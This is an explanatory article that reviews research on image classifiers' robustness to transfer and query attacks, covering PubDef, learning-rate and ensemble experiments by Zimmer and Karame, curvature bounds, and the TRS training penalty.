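Sitawarin and colleagues suggest pairing PubDef with a defence against query attacks, and they tested this with random input noise. Noise of size 0.02 raised PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries of Square Attack from 8.8 to 79.8 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for the adversarially trained classifier with the same noise. With noise of size 0.01, PubDef reached 75.6 per cent and the adversarially trained classifier 76.5 per cent.

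Most of this protection comes from the noise, which alone raised the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.2 to 66.2 per cent. The noise also lowers PubDef's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 96.1 to 88.9 per cent and shrinks its lead over adversarial training from 10.8 points to 3.9. The published test of PubDef with noise covers only Square Attack. An attacker who averages repeated answers might do better, and PopSkipJump would be a harder test of a service that hides its scores.

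### More vulnerable than what?

PubDef, which hardens a classifier against transfer attacks, can make it more or less vulnerable to query attacks, depending on the defence it replaces. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 1,000 queries falls from 67.3 to 8.8 per cent when PubDef replaces adversarial training, but rises from 0.2 to 8.8 per cent when the classifier previously had no defence.

Showing that the hardening itself did harm requires a comparison with the same classifier trained without it. By that standard, PubDef did no harm on CIFAR-10, and its boundary seems to have moved slightly outwards. The fall in r from 1 to 0.5 in the worked example can happen, but it did not happen to PubDef on CIFAR-10. Results on the other data sets are mixed. On CIFAR-100, PubDef was ahead of the undefended classifier after 100 queries but behind it after 1,000, at 0.3 against 1.8 per cent. On ImageNet, it did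 clearly better than no defence under Square Attack and GeoDA, but slightly worse under HopSkipJump, which had made little progress in that test.

PubDef shows that robustness to transfer attacks can increase greatly while robustness to query attacks hardly improves. A trade-off would require one to fall as the other rises in otherwise identical classifiers. Zimmer and Karame report such a trade-off when they lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

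## Do training settings trade one kind of robustness for the other?

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a number that a developer sets before training. Changing it requires no adversarial examples, so it would be a simple way to harden a classifier. Zimmer and Karame changed four hyperparameters one at a time and tested each classifier against a transfer attack and a query attack. Lowering the learning rate made the classifier much more resistant to the transfer attack but less resistant to the query attack. They attribute both effects to a loss of smoothness.

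### The four settings and the two attacks

Training works through the pictures in small groups called batches. After each batch, the program updates every weight θ in three steps:

g = (average gradient over the batch) + λθ

v ← μv + g

θ ← θ − ηv

The learning rate, η, is 0.1 by default. The batch size is the number of pictures in the average, 128 by default. Weight decay, λ, pulls every weight towards zero and is 0.0005 by default. Momentum, μ, carries over part of the previous step and is 0.9 by default.

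Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its average gradient is 0.02. Weight decay adds 0.00025 to the gradient, so the first step lowers the weight by about 0.002. If the gradient stays the same, momentum gradually makes the steps 1/(1 − μ) = 10 times as long. A learning rate of 0.0001 would make every step a thousandth as long.

Zimmer and Karame trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes through the data and averaged each result over three runs. They ran both attacks on 1,000 pictures with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The transfer attack was Common Weakness, with ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with the default settings. It looks for an alteration that raises the surrogates' loss even when the alteration changes slightly, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one surrogate.

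### Lowering the learning rate

These are the results for a single ResNet-18. Transfer accuracy and query accuracy are its robust accuracy against the two attacks.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Query accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.0004 | 85% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
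| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

The trade-off becomes much less favorable as the learning rate falls. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises transfer accuracy by 30 points and reduces query accuracy by only two points and clean accuracy by four. The next tenfold reduction raises transfer accuracy by 17 points but reduces query accuracy by seven and clean accuracy by six. Raising the learning rate above the default doesn't improve robustness to either attack, so a provider that already uses the default can't improve query robustness this way.

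The trade-off is much worse on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised transfer accuracy from 11 to 20 per cent, but reduced query accuracy from 34 to 12 per cent and clean accuracy from 69 to 47 per cent.

Query accuracy fell partly because clean accuracy fell, since a picture the classifier already gets wrong can't count as robust. At the default learning rate on CIFAR-10, 26 of every 95 correctly labelled pictures survived the query attack. If the same share had survived at a learning rate of 0.0001, query accuracy would have been 23 per cent. It was 13 per cent, so about three of the 13 lost points come from lower clean accuracy and ten from weaker resistance to the attack. On ImageNet, lower clean accuracy accounts for about half of the 22-point fall.

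An ImageNet classifier that mislabels more than half of all unaltered pictures probably needs more training. Zimmer and Karame trained every classifier for 90 passes, regardless of learning rate, which may be too few when the rate is so low. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of learning rate and incomplete training. Researchers could separate them by training all the classifiers to the same clean accuracy.

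The limit of 500 queries also matters. In the earlier test of altered scores, Square Attack with 2,500 queries fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on nearly every picture. With that many queries, classifiers trained at either learning rate might end up with accuracy near zero, so the learning rate may affect how quickly the attack succeeds more than whether it succeeds.

### The other three settings

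The trade-off is much harder to find when the other settings change. Each row below compares the default classifier with one that differs in a single setting. The figures come from the longer version of Zimmer and Karame's paper.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Query accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 0.0005 to 0.000004 | 95% to 87% | 0% to 41% | 28% to 26% |
| Weight decay, 0.0005 to 0.01 | 95% to 79% | 0% to 11% | 28% to 16% |
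| Momentum, 0.9 to 0.8 | 95% to 95% | 0% to 0% | 29% to 28% |
| Momentum, 0.9 to 0.99 | 95% to 84% | 0% to 4% | 29% to 17% |
| Batch size, 128 to 1,024 | 95% to 93% | 0% to 12% | 34% to 36% |
| Batch size, 128 to 2,048 | 95% to 91% | 0% to 27% | 34% to 28% |

Zimmer and Karame expected more weight decay to increase robustness to query attacks and reduce robustness to transfer attacks. Raising it to 0.01 had the opposite effects and lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 41 points, with almost no loss of robustness to query attacks. But the 41-point gain is an isolated peak, since the next lower and next higher values of weight decay gave gains of 27 and 18 points.

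Momentum made little difference until it reached 0.99. The formula for step length suggests why. Lowering momentum from 0.9 to 0.8 only halves the eventual step length, about as a learning rate of 0.05 would, and transfer accuracy was still zero at that learning rate. Raising momentum to 0.99 makes the steps ten times as long, equivalent to a learning rate of 1, which is beyond the range of learning rates that Zimmer and Karame tested. Query accuracy again fell at this setting, although it should have risen according to the pattern.

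A batch size of 1,024 improved accuracy under transfer attacks by 12 points without reducing accuracy under query attacks. A larger batch works somewhat like a lower learning rate because it means fewer steps in each pass through the data. But accuracy under query attacks fell only at a batch size of 2,048.

The default classifier's query accuracy ranges from 26 to 34 per cent across the four series of experiments, so differences of one or two points mean little. The 13-point fall at the lowest learning rate is larger than that 8-point range.

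### Searching for settings that serve both aims

Some changes improved robustness to transfer attacks with little loss of robustness to query attacks, so a combination might do better still. Zimmer and Karame searched for one with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It tries 20 combinations of settings, keeps those that no other combination beats on every goal, and mixes their values to produce the next 20. They ran five rounds, trying 100 combinations in total.

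The two goals of the search were high clean accuracy and a high value for the lower of transfer and query accuracy. A classifier with 60 per cent accuracy against one attack and 10 per cent against the other would score only 10 on the second goal. From the results, Zimmer and Karame chose the most robust classifier whose clean accuracy was no more than five points below that of the average single model in their earlier experiments.

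The tuned single model had 87 per cent clean accuracy, 51 per cent transfer accuracy and 30 per cent query accuracy. Its learning rate was 0.129, slightly above the default. The big changes were a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay of 0.000021, about 24 times smaller than usual. Changing only the batch size had given 12 per cent transfer accuracy, and a similar reduction in weight decay alone had given 17 per cent, so the two seem to work much better together.

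Zimmer and Karame report that tuning gains 43 points against transfer attacks and two against query attacks, compared with the average of all the settings they tried. A provider would more naturally start from the default settings. Compared with those, tuning gains 51 points against transfer attacks, leaves accuracy under query attacks within its usual range, and lowers clean accuracy by eight points. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the best of 100 noisy results is likely to be partly luck, and Zimmer and Karame do not report testing the best setting again on new pictures.

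The tuned settings also shortened training from an average of 186 passes to 41, but finding them meant training 100 classifiers. Even if each classifier had stopped after 41 passes, the search would have taken as much computing as 22 ordinary training runs. A provider could skip the search by reusing the published settings, if they work as well on its own data.

### Several models trained on separate data

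A provider can also use an ensemble, which runs several models on each picture and averages their logits. Zimmer and Karame tested two kinds. In one, every model trained on the full data set, starting from different random weights. In the other, each model trained on a separate share of the data. The results below are for the default settings.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Query accuracy |
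|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Seven models, same data | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Three models, separate data | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Five models, separate data | 89% | 45% | 45% |
| Seven models, separate data | 86% | 63% | 41% |

Averaging several models helped against query attacks, while training them on separate data helped against transfer attacks. Every ensemble with separate data resisted both attacks better than the single model did. These ensembles were less accurate on clean pictures, since each member of the seven-model ensemble learned from only about 5,700 pictures instead of 40,000. The seven-model ensemble also takes roughly seven times as much computing as a single model to answer a query.

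Zimmer and Karame attribute the resistance to transfer attacks to greater differences between the ensemble members. They do not report results for a single model trained on one small share of the data, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from less data. The idea came from the group's earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024), which gave each member separate data and also varied the architectures and training methods. Compared with conventional ensembles, this raised accuracy under the Common Weakness attack by up to 41 points, but the paper did not test query attacks.

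The learning rate also has its largest effects in ensembles with separate data. In their abstract, Zimmer and Karame report gains of up to 64 per cent against transfer attacks and 28 per cent against query attacks, both for the three-model ensemble. Its accuracy under transfer attacks was 2 per cent at a learning rate of 0.4 and 66 per cent at 0.001. Its accuracy under query attacks rose from 20 per cent at 0.0001 to 48 per cent at 0.1, but its clean accuracy also rose from 75 to 92 per cent over the same range.

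In other ensembles, a lower learning rate can reduce clean accuracy and accuracy under both attacks. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.0001 in the seven-model ensemble reduced clean accuracy from 86 to 65 per cent, transfer accuracy from 63 to 61 per cent and query accuracy from 41 to 20 per cent. At the lowest rate, the transfer attack changed few of the ensemble's correct classifications, so greater robustness to that attack could have raised transfer accuracy only slightly.

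The two kinds of robustness can also improve together. Zimmer and Karame trained an ensemble of five MobileNetV2 networks, a different architecture, on separate data with an uneven mix of classes. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 12 to 54 per cent and under query attacks from 34 to 42 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 88 to 84 per cent.

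### The same clean accuracy, very different robustness

Most of these methods reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, so comparing classifiers that lose about the same amount is fairer. All the CIFAR-10 classifiers below label between 85 and 87 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Zimmer and Karame report results for adversarial training and JPEG compression only as differences from their tuned models, so the figures here for those two methods are calculated from the differences.

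| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Query accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, learning rate 0.0008 | 87% | 39% | 21% |
| One model, JPEG compression of inputs | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| One model, tuned settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven models, separate data, default settings | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| Five models, separate data, tuned settings | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

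A provider willing to lose eight or nine points of clean accuracy can gain far more robustness from adversarial training than from lowering the learning rate. Adversarial training gave the best protection against both attacks, and its accuracy under query attack was more than twice that of the tuned single model. These figures are believable because the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the PubDef tests did about as well on all three measures.

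The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the adversarial training follows published recipes that also use data augmentation (extra training pictures made by altering existing ones), which may account for some of the advantage. Zimmer and Karame argue for tuning mainly because adversarial training needs so much computing. They calculate that adversarial training improves robustness by 21 points on average over their tuned classifiers. For the single model, though, the improvement was 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 against query attacks.

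### An attacker who trains better surrogates

All ten surrogates in the transfer attack used the default settings, so the target becomes less like them when the provider lowers its learning rate. This mismatch might account for part of the gain in transfer accuracy, in which case an attacker could reduce the gain by training surrogates at the lower rate too.

Neither the conference paper nor its longer version reports such a test. The omission is notable because Andreina and colleagues had described a transfer attacker as someone who knows the target's architecture, data and hyperparameters. A provider can keep its learning rate secret, but an attacker who is already training ten surrogates could easily work around this by spreading their learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1.

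Matching the target's learning rate might not help an attacker much. Two models trained at a low learning rate might differ from each other as much as either differs from a model trained at the default rate. In that case, even a well-informed attacker would have poor surrogates.

With adversarial training, transfer attacks do tend to work better when the surrogate was trained the same way as the target. Djilani and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers using both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. Against robust targets, the adversarially trained surrogates raised attack success by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and the success rate of one attack, GHOST, rose from 0.5 to 8.2 per cent on a large robust model. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered success by an average of 35 points. A test that uses only ordinary surrogates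 can therefore make an unusually trained target look more robust than it is, although the robust models still resisted most of the matched attacks.

### Adversarial training against a wider range of attacks

Square Attack and Common Weakness are only two attacks, and a defence could do well against both by chance. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives the success rates of five of these attacks. LGV uses many slight variations of its surrogate, while BASES and TREMBA are hybrid attacks.

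| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Surrogate | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| BASES | Surrogates and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| Square Attack | Queries with scores | 79.0% | 16.1% |
| SignFlip | Queries with labels only | 40% or less | 4.3% |

Adversarial training changed which attack worked best. LGV, which sends no queries, did best against the ordinary model, but Square Attack did best by a wide margin against the adversarially trained one. Giving the hybrid attacks four times as many queries did not close the gap between the two models.

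The protection weakens when the attacker can make larger changes. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries, Square Attack succeeded against the adversarially trained model 79 per cent of the time, matching its success rate against the ordinary model at 4/255. Adversarial training made the attacker use larger changes, but a provider that cannot rule out such changes would still be exposed.

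Djilani and colleagues also compared nine robust models. Among those with standard adversarial training, Square Attack's success rate fell from 20.6 per cent on a ResNet-18 to 15.1 per cent on a larger network. The rate was even lower on four much larger models trained with extensive data augmentation, but it hardly varied with their size. Against these four models, transfer attacks with ordinary surrogates succeeded on barely 1 per cent of pictures. In general, models that were more robust to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks run with full access to the weights, were also more robust to transfer and query attacks, though the gains levelled off among the strongest models.

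One exception was a classifier that combined a robust model with an ordinary one to recover some clean accuracy. It ranked second on the public AutoAttack leaderboard, yet several transfer attacks worked better against it than against models with basic adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model's resemblance to the attackers' surrogates caused this. A provider that mixes models this way may therefore restore some of the vulnerability to transfer attacks that adversarial training had removed.

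### What happens when the scores are hidden

Zimmer and Karame gave Square Attack the confidence scores, so their results apply directly only to providers that return them. They did not test a label-only attack on classifiers trained at different learning rates. There is some evidence that adversarial training helps against label-only attacks. SignFlip rarely succeeded against the robust ResNet-50, and HopSkipJump had to change inputs much more in the PubDef tests. The SignFlip result is modest evidence because SignFlip was also among the weakest attacks on the ordinary model.

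Hiding the scores may or may not prevent a low learning rate from weakening resistance to query attacks. If the lower rate brings the decision boundary closer to the pictures, label-only attacks should benefit too, and the weakness would remain. If it mainly makes the scores a better guide for random search, a provider that returns only labels could lower the learning rate and gain resistance to transfer attacks while losing little resistance to query attacks. Running a label-only attack such as RayS on the same classifiers would help distinguish these explanations.

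## Does smoothness explain the trade-off?

Zimmer and Karame attribute their learning-rate results to smoothness. They argue that a lower learning rate makes a classifier less smooth. This would place adversarial examples closer to the original pictures, which helps query attacks, but make examples from other models less effective. The argument about queries is plausible, although its formula overstates the effect. The argument about transfer conflicts with its own formula, which gives a less smooth target a worse bound. A fall in gradient similarity, which Zimmer and Karame also measured, is a better explanation for the resistance to transfer.

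### Measuring curvature

The Hessian H is a table of the loss's second derivatives. For the cat photograph it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, which record how fast each slope in the gradient g changes as each value in the picture changes. For a small alteration δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The last term is the change in loss that the slopes at the original picture don't account for. For a step of length t, it is at most ½σt², where σ, the largest eigenvalue of H, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most. A smooth classifier has a small σ.

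Suppose the gradient has length 2 and an attacker moves the picture 0.4 along it. The gradient alone raises the loss by 0.8. Curvature adds at most 0.08 if σ is 1, but it can add up to 0.8 if σ is 10.

### From the learning rate to σ

The claimed causal chain starts with the weights, which training moves towards the bottom of a valley in the loss. If the valley is a parabola with curvature k, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate. When ηk is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves the valley. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out valleys with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.0001 allows curvatures up to 20,000. Momentum and random batches change these numbers, but Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work in which the final curvature was still roughly inversely proportional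 to the learning rate.

A network's first layer multiplies the picture by weights, so a small change to the picture affects the later layers in the same way as some small change to those weights. A classifier that tolerates small changes to its weights should therefore also tolerate small changes to the picture. Zimmer and Karame express this as a rough proportionality between the largest eigenvalues of two Hessians, one with respect to the weights and one with respect to the picture. They adapt this relation from earlier papers and check it by experiment.

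They computed σ for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures on classifiers trained at different learning rates, and it rose as the learning rate fell. On all 10,000 test pictures, they also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of one surrogate, trained at the default rate of 0.1, and those of targets trained at various rates. The similarities were widely spread around a median of about 0.25 at high rates, but clustered more tightly at low rates, where the median approached 0.

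That second measurement could explain most of the resistance to transfer without smoothness. Under the earlier linear approximation, a transferred step raises the target's loss in proportion to the cosine. If the cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.02, about the size expected for two random directions, the step loses more than 90% of its effect. But the surrogate was trained at the default learning rate, as in the transfer attack, so the fall may reflect only the difference in learning rates. Comparing the gradients of two models trained at the same low rate would help settle this, and would not require an attack.

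Flatness in the weights is an unreliable guide to smoothness in the input when the training method changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, gave ordinary classifiers extra training on adversarial examples and found that the curvature of the loss with respect to the input fell sharply. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) reports that the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights has larger top eigenvalues in adversarially trained models than in ordinary ones. Adversarial training thus seems to make a model smoother in its input and sharper in its weights. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 paper's derivation concerns the loss on adversarial examples, and according to the paper that loss should curve more than the loss on ordinary pictures.

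### How far must a query attack go?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, assuming that the loss near the picture is exactly quadratic. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and r the ℓ₂ distance the attacker must cover. At best for the attacker, the gradient and the greatest curvature point the same way, so a step of length r raises the loss by ‖g‖r + ½σr². Setting this equal to c and solving gives

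r ≥ (‖g‖/σ) · (√(1 + 2σc/‖g‖²) − 1).

They also give a simpler but weaker version, which Zimmer and Karame use:

r ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, raising σ from 0 to 1 lowers the simple version from 0.5 to 0.25 but the full version only to 0.45, so the simple version exaggerates how much curvature shortens the distance. The table also includes the upper limit, which comes from moving in the direction of greatest curvature. This limit depends on the cosine between that direction and the gradient, which averaged 0.43 for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

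| σ | Simple lower limit | Full lower limit | Full upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 10 | negative | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 75 | negative | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The full limits support the claim that more curvature brings adversarial examples closer, as long as c and the gradient's length stay the same. The simple limit greatly exaggerates how quickly the distance shrinks as curvature grows. Above σ = 2 it falls below zero, which makes it useless because a distance can't be negative.

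The gradient's length matters as much as σ does. With σ = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the full lower limit is 0.45. With σ = 4 and ‖g‖ = 1, it is 0.50, so the guaranteed distance is slightly larger even though the curvature is four times as high. Zimmer and Karame report how σ changes with the learning rate but not how the gradient's length changes, so their measurements don't show whether the limit rises or falls.

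### Curvature also depends on confidence

A classifier's σ can change even if its decision boundary doesn't move. Many image classifiers, including the ResNets in these experiments, are piecewise linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the second derivatives of such a network's logits are zero at almost every point. An exact calculation of σ therefore measures only the curvature that comes from turning the logits into a loss. They avoid this by measuring how much the gradient changes over a small but finite step. Zimmer and Karame do not say which method they used.

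A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, shows why the method matters. Suppose the gap between its logits is 2 at the photograph and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 1. Multiplying both logits by 3 makes the classifier more confident but changes no label. The distance in the fourth row comes from the quadratic approximation, whose upper and lower limits are equal in this example.

| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 3 |
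|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| σ of the cross-entropy loss | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| True distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from the quadratic approximation | 1.17 | 3.78 |

Both classifiers have exactly the same adversarial examples, yet by this measure the second is nearly five times as smooth, and its boundary is more than three times as far away according to the approximation. Square Attack would also accept and reject the same changes on both, because it checks only whether the gap between the classes has shrunk.

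Well-trained networks are often extremely confident, like the second classifier. If a low learning rate leaves a network less confident, its σ on ordinary pictures could rise for that reason alone. Zimmer and Karame describe no correction for confidence, so the rise in σ they measured might overstate how much the boundary's shape changed.

### Does a smoother classifier withstand queries better?

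Stronger evidence that smoothness increases the distance comes from training a classifier specifically to be smooth. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with a penalty on large changes in the gradient:

(1/h²) · average of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly, and h sets the step length. The method, CURE, uses no adversarial examples in training. Its evaluation on CIFAR-10 used a 20-step gradient attack with full access to the weights and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

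| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, so low curvature is probably an important part of why adversarial training works. CURE also lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by almost 14 points. Its curvature penalty may have changed the length of the gradient too, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of curvature.

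These results concern how far an attacker has to move the picture. The number of queries also depends on how hard it is to find the right direction, and smoothness makes that easier. If the curvature of the loss is at most σ in every direction, whether upward or downward, a step of length t changes the gradient by at most σt. For a gradient of length 2 and a step of 0.2, the change is at most 0.2 when σ is 1, so an attacker can reuse the old gradient estimate. When σ is 10, the change can be as large as the gradient itself, and the old estimate may be useless.

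Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same effect with full-access attacks. These are the robust accuracies of a CIFAR-10 classifier before and after extra training on adversarial examples, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| 7 gradient steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20 gradient steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

A one-step attack did nearly as well as a twenty-step attack against the smoother classifier. The adversarial examples within the perturbation budget were easier to find, but there were far fewer of them.

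Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump should benefit from smoothness in a similar way, because they estimate the boundary's orientation most accurately when it is nearly flat across the probes. A smooth classifier therefore makes query attacks search farther but more efficiently. The extra distance seems to matter more in practice than the efficiency, because adversarially trained classifiers are smooth and also resisted query attacks best in the earlier tests. Those classifiers differ from ordinary ones in other ways, so the tests don't measure the effect of smoothness alone.

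### What the transfer bound implies

For transfer attacks, Zimmer and Karame use an upper bound on the probability that two models both label a picture correctly and both mislabel its altered version. The bound is the sum of a term for the surrogate and a term for the target. The target's term is

ξ / [L_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²].

The symbols have these meanings:

- ξ is the target's average loss on unaltered pictures, also called its risk.
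- L_min is the smallest loss that the target gives to any wrong label on any picture.
- ε is the perturbation budget in ℓ₂ distance.
- B is an upper limit on the length of the target's gradient.
- S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients on any picture.
- σ is the target's largest curvature on any picture.

The denominator is the loss on a wrong label minus the most that slope and curvature could reduce it. A larger σ increases the amount subtracted, so the denominator shrinks and the bound rises. Zimmer and Karame state the opposite in Proposition 1, that the bound falls when the target's σ rises. The AAAI proceedings version has the same proposition and minus sign, so the conflict is not a misprint in one version.

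The bound could still fall if a lower learning rate reduced gradient similarity enough to outweigh the rise in curvature. Suppose L_min is 1, ε and B are both 0.5, and the risk is 0.05.

| Gradient similarity S | Target's σ | Denominator | Target's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.452 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.473 | 0.106 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.373 | 0.134 |

Reducing the similarity to 0 lowers the term by only 0.005, while doubling the curvature raises it by 0.028. In this example, a rise in σ to 0.48 cancels the gain from lower similarity. In general, a fall in S from 0.25 to 0 can offset a rise in σ of only about 0.083 times B/ε. Unless the gradients are very large compared with the budget, that is tiny compared with the changes in σ on a plot that runs to 75.

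A lower learning rate could also affect ξ and B. Clean accuracy fell at the lowest rates, so the average loss may have risen, which would raise the bound further. Smaller gradients would lower the bound. Zimmer and Karame say σ is related to B, which suggests the two rise together, but they give no measurements of B.

The measurements also differ from the quantities in the formula. The bound depends on the largest similarity and the largest curvature on any picture, whereas Zimmer and Karame measured the distributions of both over a sample and reported averages or medians. The median similarity can be near 0 even if the two gradients are closely aligned on a few pictures, and those pictures would determine S.

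The proof also has a gap. The original theorem limits the curvature of the loss everywhere, including at altered pictures. Zimmer and Karame replace this limit with the largest curvature at the unaltered pictures, which can't be larger and may be much smaller, because a loss can be nearly flat at an unaltered picture and bend sharply a short distance away. The resulting bound is tighter than the one already proved and doesn't follow from it.

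The bound holds only if its denominator is positive, which is probably not the case in the CIFAR-10 experiments. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ₂ distance of up to 1.74, so the curvature term can reach about 3σ. If the classifier gives a wrong label a score of 0.5 or more on even one picture, L_min is at most 0.69. Even with a gradient of zero, the denominator can then be positive only if σ is below 0.23.

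This doesn't undermine the measured improvement in transfer accuracy, because an upper bound on the success rate can rise while the true rate falls. For example, a true rate that fell from 0.10 to 0.02 would satisfy bounds that rose from 0.111 to 0.134. The experiment shows that targets trained at a low rate resisted the surrogates tested, but the bound doesn't show that their lower smoothness was the reason.

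### Making models smoother to prevent transfer

The bound comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*. They drew the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that developers should make models smoother to reduce transfer between them. Their theorem uses the same curvature limit for both models. Zimmer and Karame replace it with separate limits for the surrogate and the target.

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer. For an attack that usually succeeds on the surrogate, it has roughly the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is now the smallest cosine between the two gradients. Greater smoothness raises C and lowers k, so the lower bound rises while the upper bound falls. Smoothness therefore makes gradient similarity a better predictor of transfer. If both models are smooth, transfer is likely when their gradients are closely aligned and unlikely when they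 are at right angles. The gradients at the original picture are a much weaker guide when both models are rough, because the decision boundaries can run close together even if the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere.

On this view, smoothness can help or hurt the provider, depending on how similar the target and surrogate models are. Ordinary targets and surrogates are fairly smooth and have partly aligned gradients, so adversarial examples transfer well between them. A low learning rate may help the provider because it removes the alignment, even though it makes the target less smooth. If so, removing the alignment while keeping the target smooth should help more.

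Yang and colleagues tried this on ensembles. For every pair of models F and G in an ensemble, they added a penalty to the training loss:

λ_a · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max(‖g_F‖ + ‖g_G‖).

The cosine part pushes the two gradients towards being at right angles to each other. It uses the absolute value because minimising the plain cosine would favour gradients that point in opposite directions, which would make the models contradict each other. For the other part, the program searches a small region around each picture for the point where the gradients are longest, and penalises their length there.

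The following results are for CIFAR-10 under a 50-step gradient attack with full access to the ensemble. DVERGE was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Ensemble training | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.01 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, plus gradient length at the original picture | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
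| Full TRS penalty | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Reducing the similarity alone gave no protection against this attack. Penalising the gradient only at the original picture helped a little, and penalising it throughout the surrounding region helped much more.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well examples from outside models transfer to the ensemble, which the full-access test doesn't show. They used surrogate ensembles of three, five and eight ordinarily trained models, made 18 attempts on each picture and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, the TRS ensemble kept more than 25 per cent accuracy, while every other ensemble in the comparison fell below 6 per cent. Here a method designed to make the target smoother also made it more resistant to transfer.

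The experiment penalizes the length of the gradient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. Yang and colleagues argue that keeping gradients short across a region also limits how fast they can change. But shorter gradients would reduce transfer even if the curvature stayed the same. The formula of Demontis and colleagues has no curvature term, and the rise in the target's loss is proportional to the length of its gradient.

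Zimmer and Karame cite Demontis and colleagues to support their claim that less smooth targets resist transfer. But Demontis and colleagues identify the target's vulnerability as one of two main factors in whether attacks transfer. Other things being equal, a classifier that is easier to fool with full access is also easier to fool by transfer. If a low learning rate brings the boundary closer to the pictures, that should help transfer attacks as well as query attacks. For transfer attacks to become less successful overall, the fall in gradient similarity would have to outweigh this effect.

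Adversarial training is the clearest counterexample to a general trade-off, because it lowers input curvature and, in the earlier comparisons, improved resistance to both transfer and query attacks. A provider therefore has no reason to make a classifier rougher for its own sake. A classifier resists transfer when its gradients differ from those of the attacker's surrogates, and lowering the learning rate is only one way to produce that difference.

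### A smooth surrogate helps the attacker

The attacker chooses the surrogate, so its smoothness need not match the target's. On a smooth surrogate, a direction that raises the loss at one point also raises it at nearby points, so the altered picture depends less on the surrogate's small irregularities, which the target is unlikely to share.

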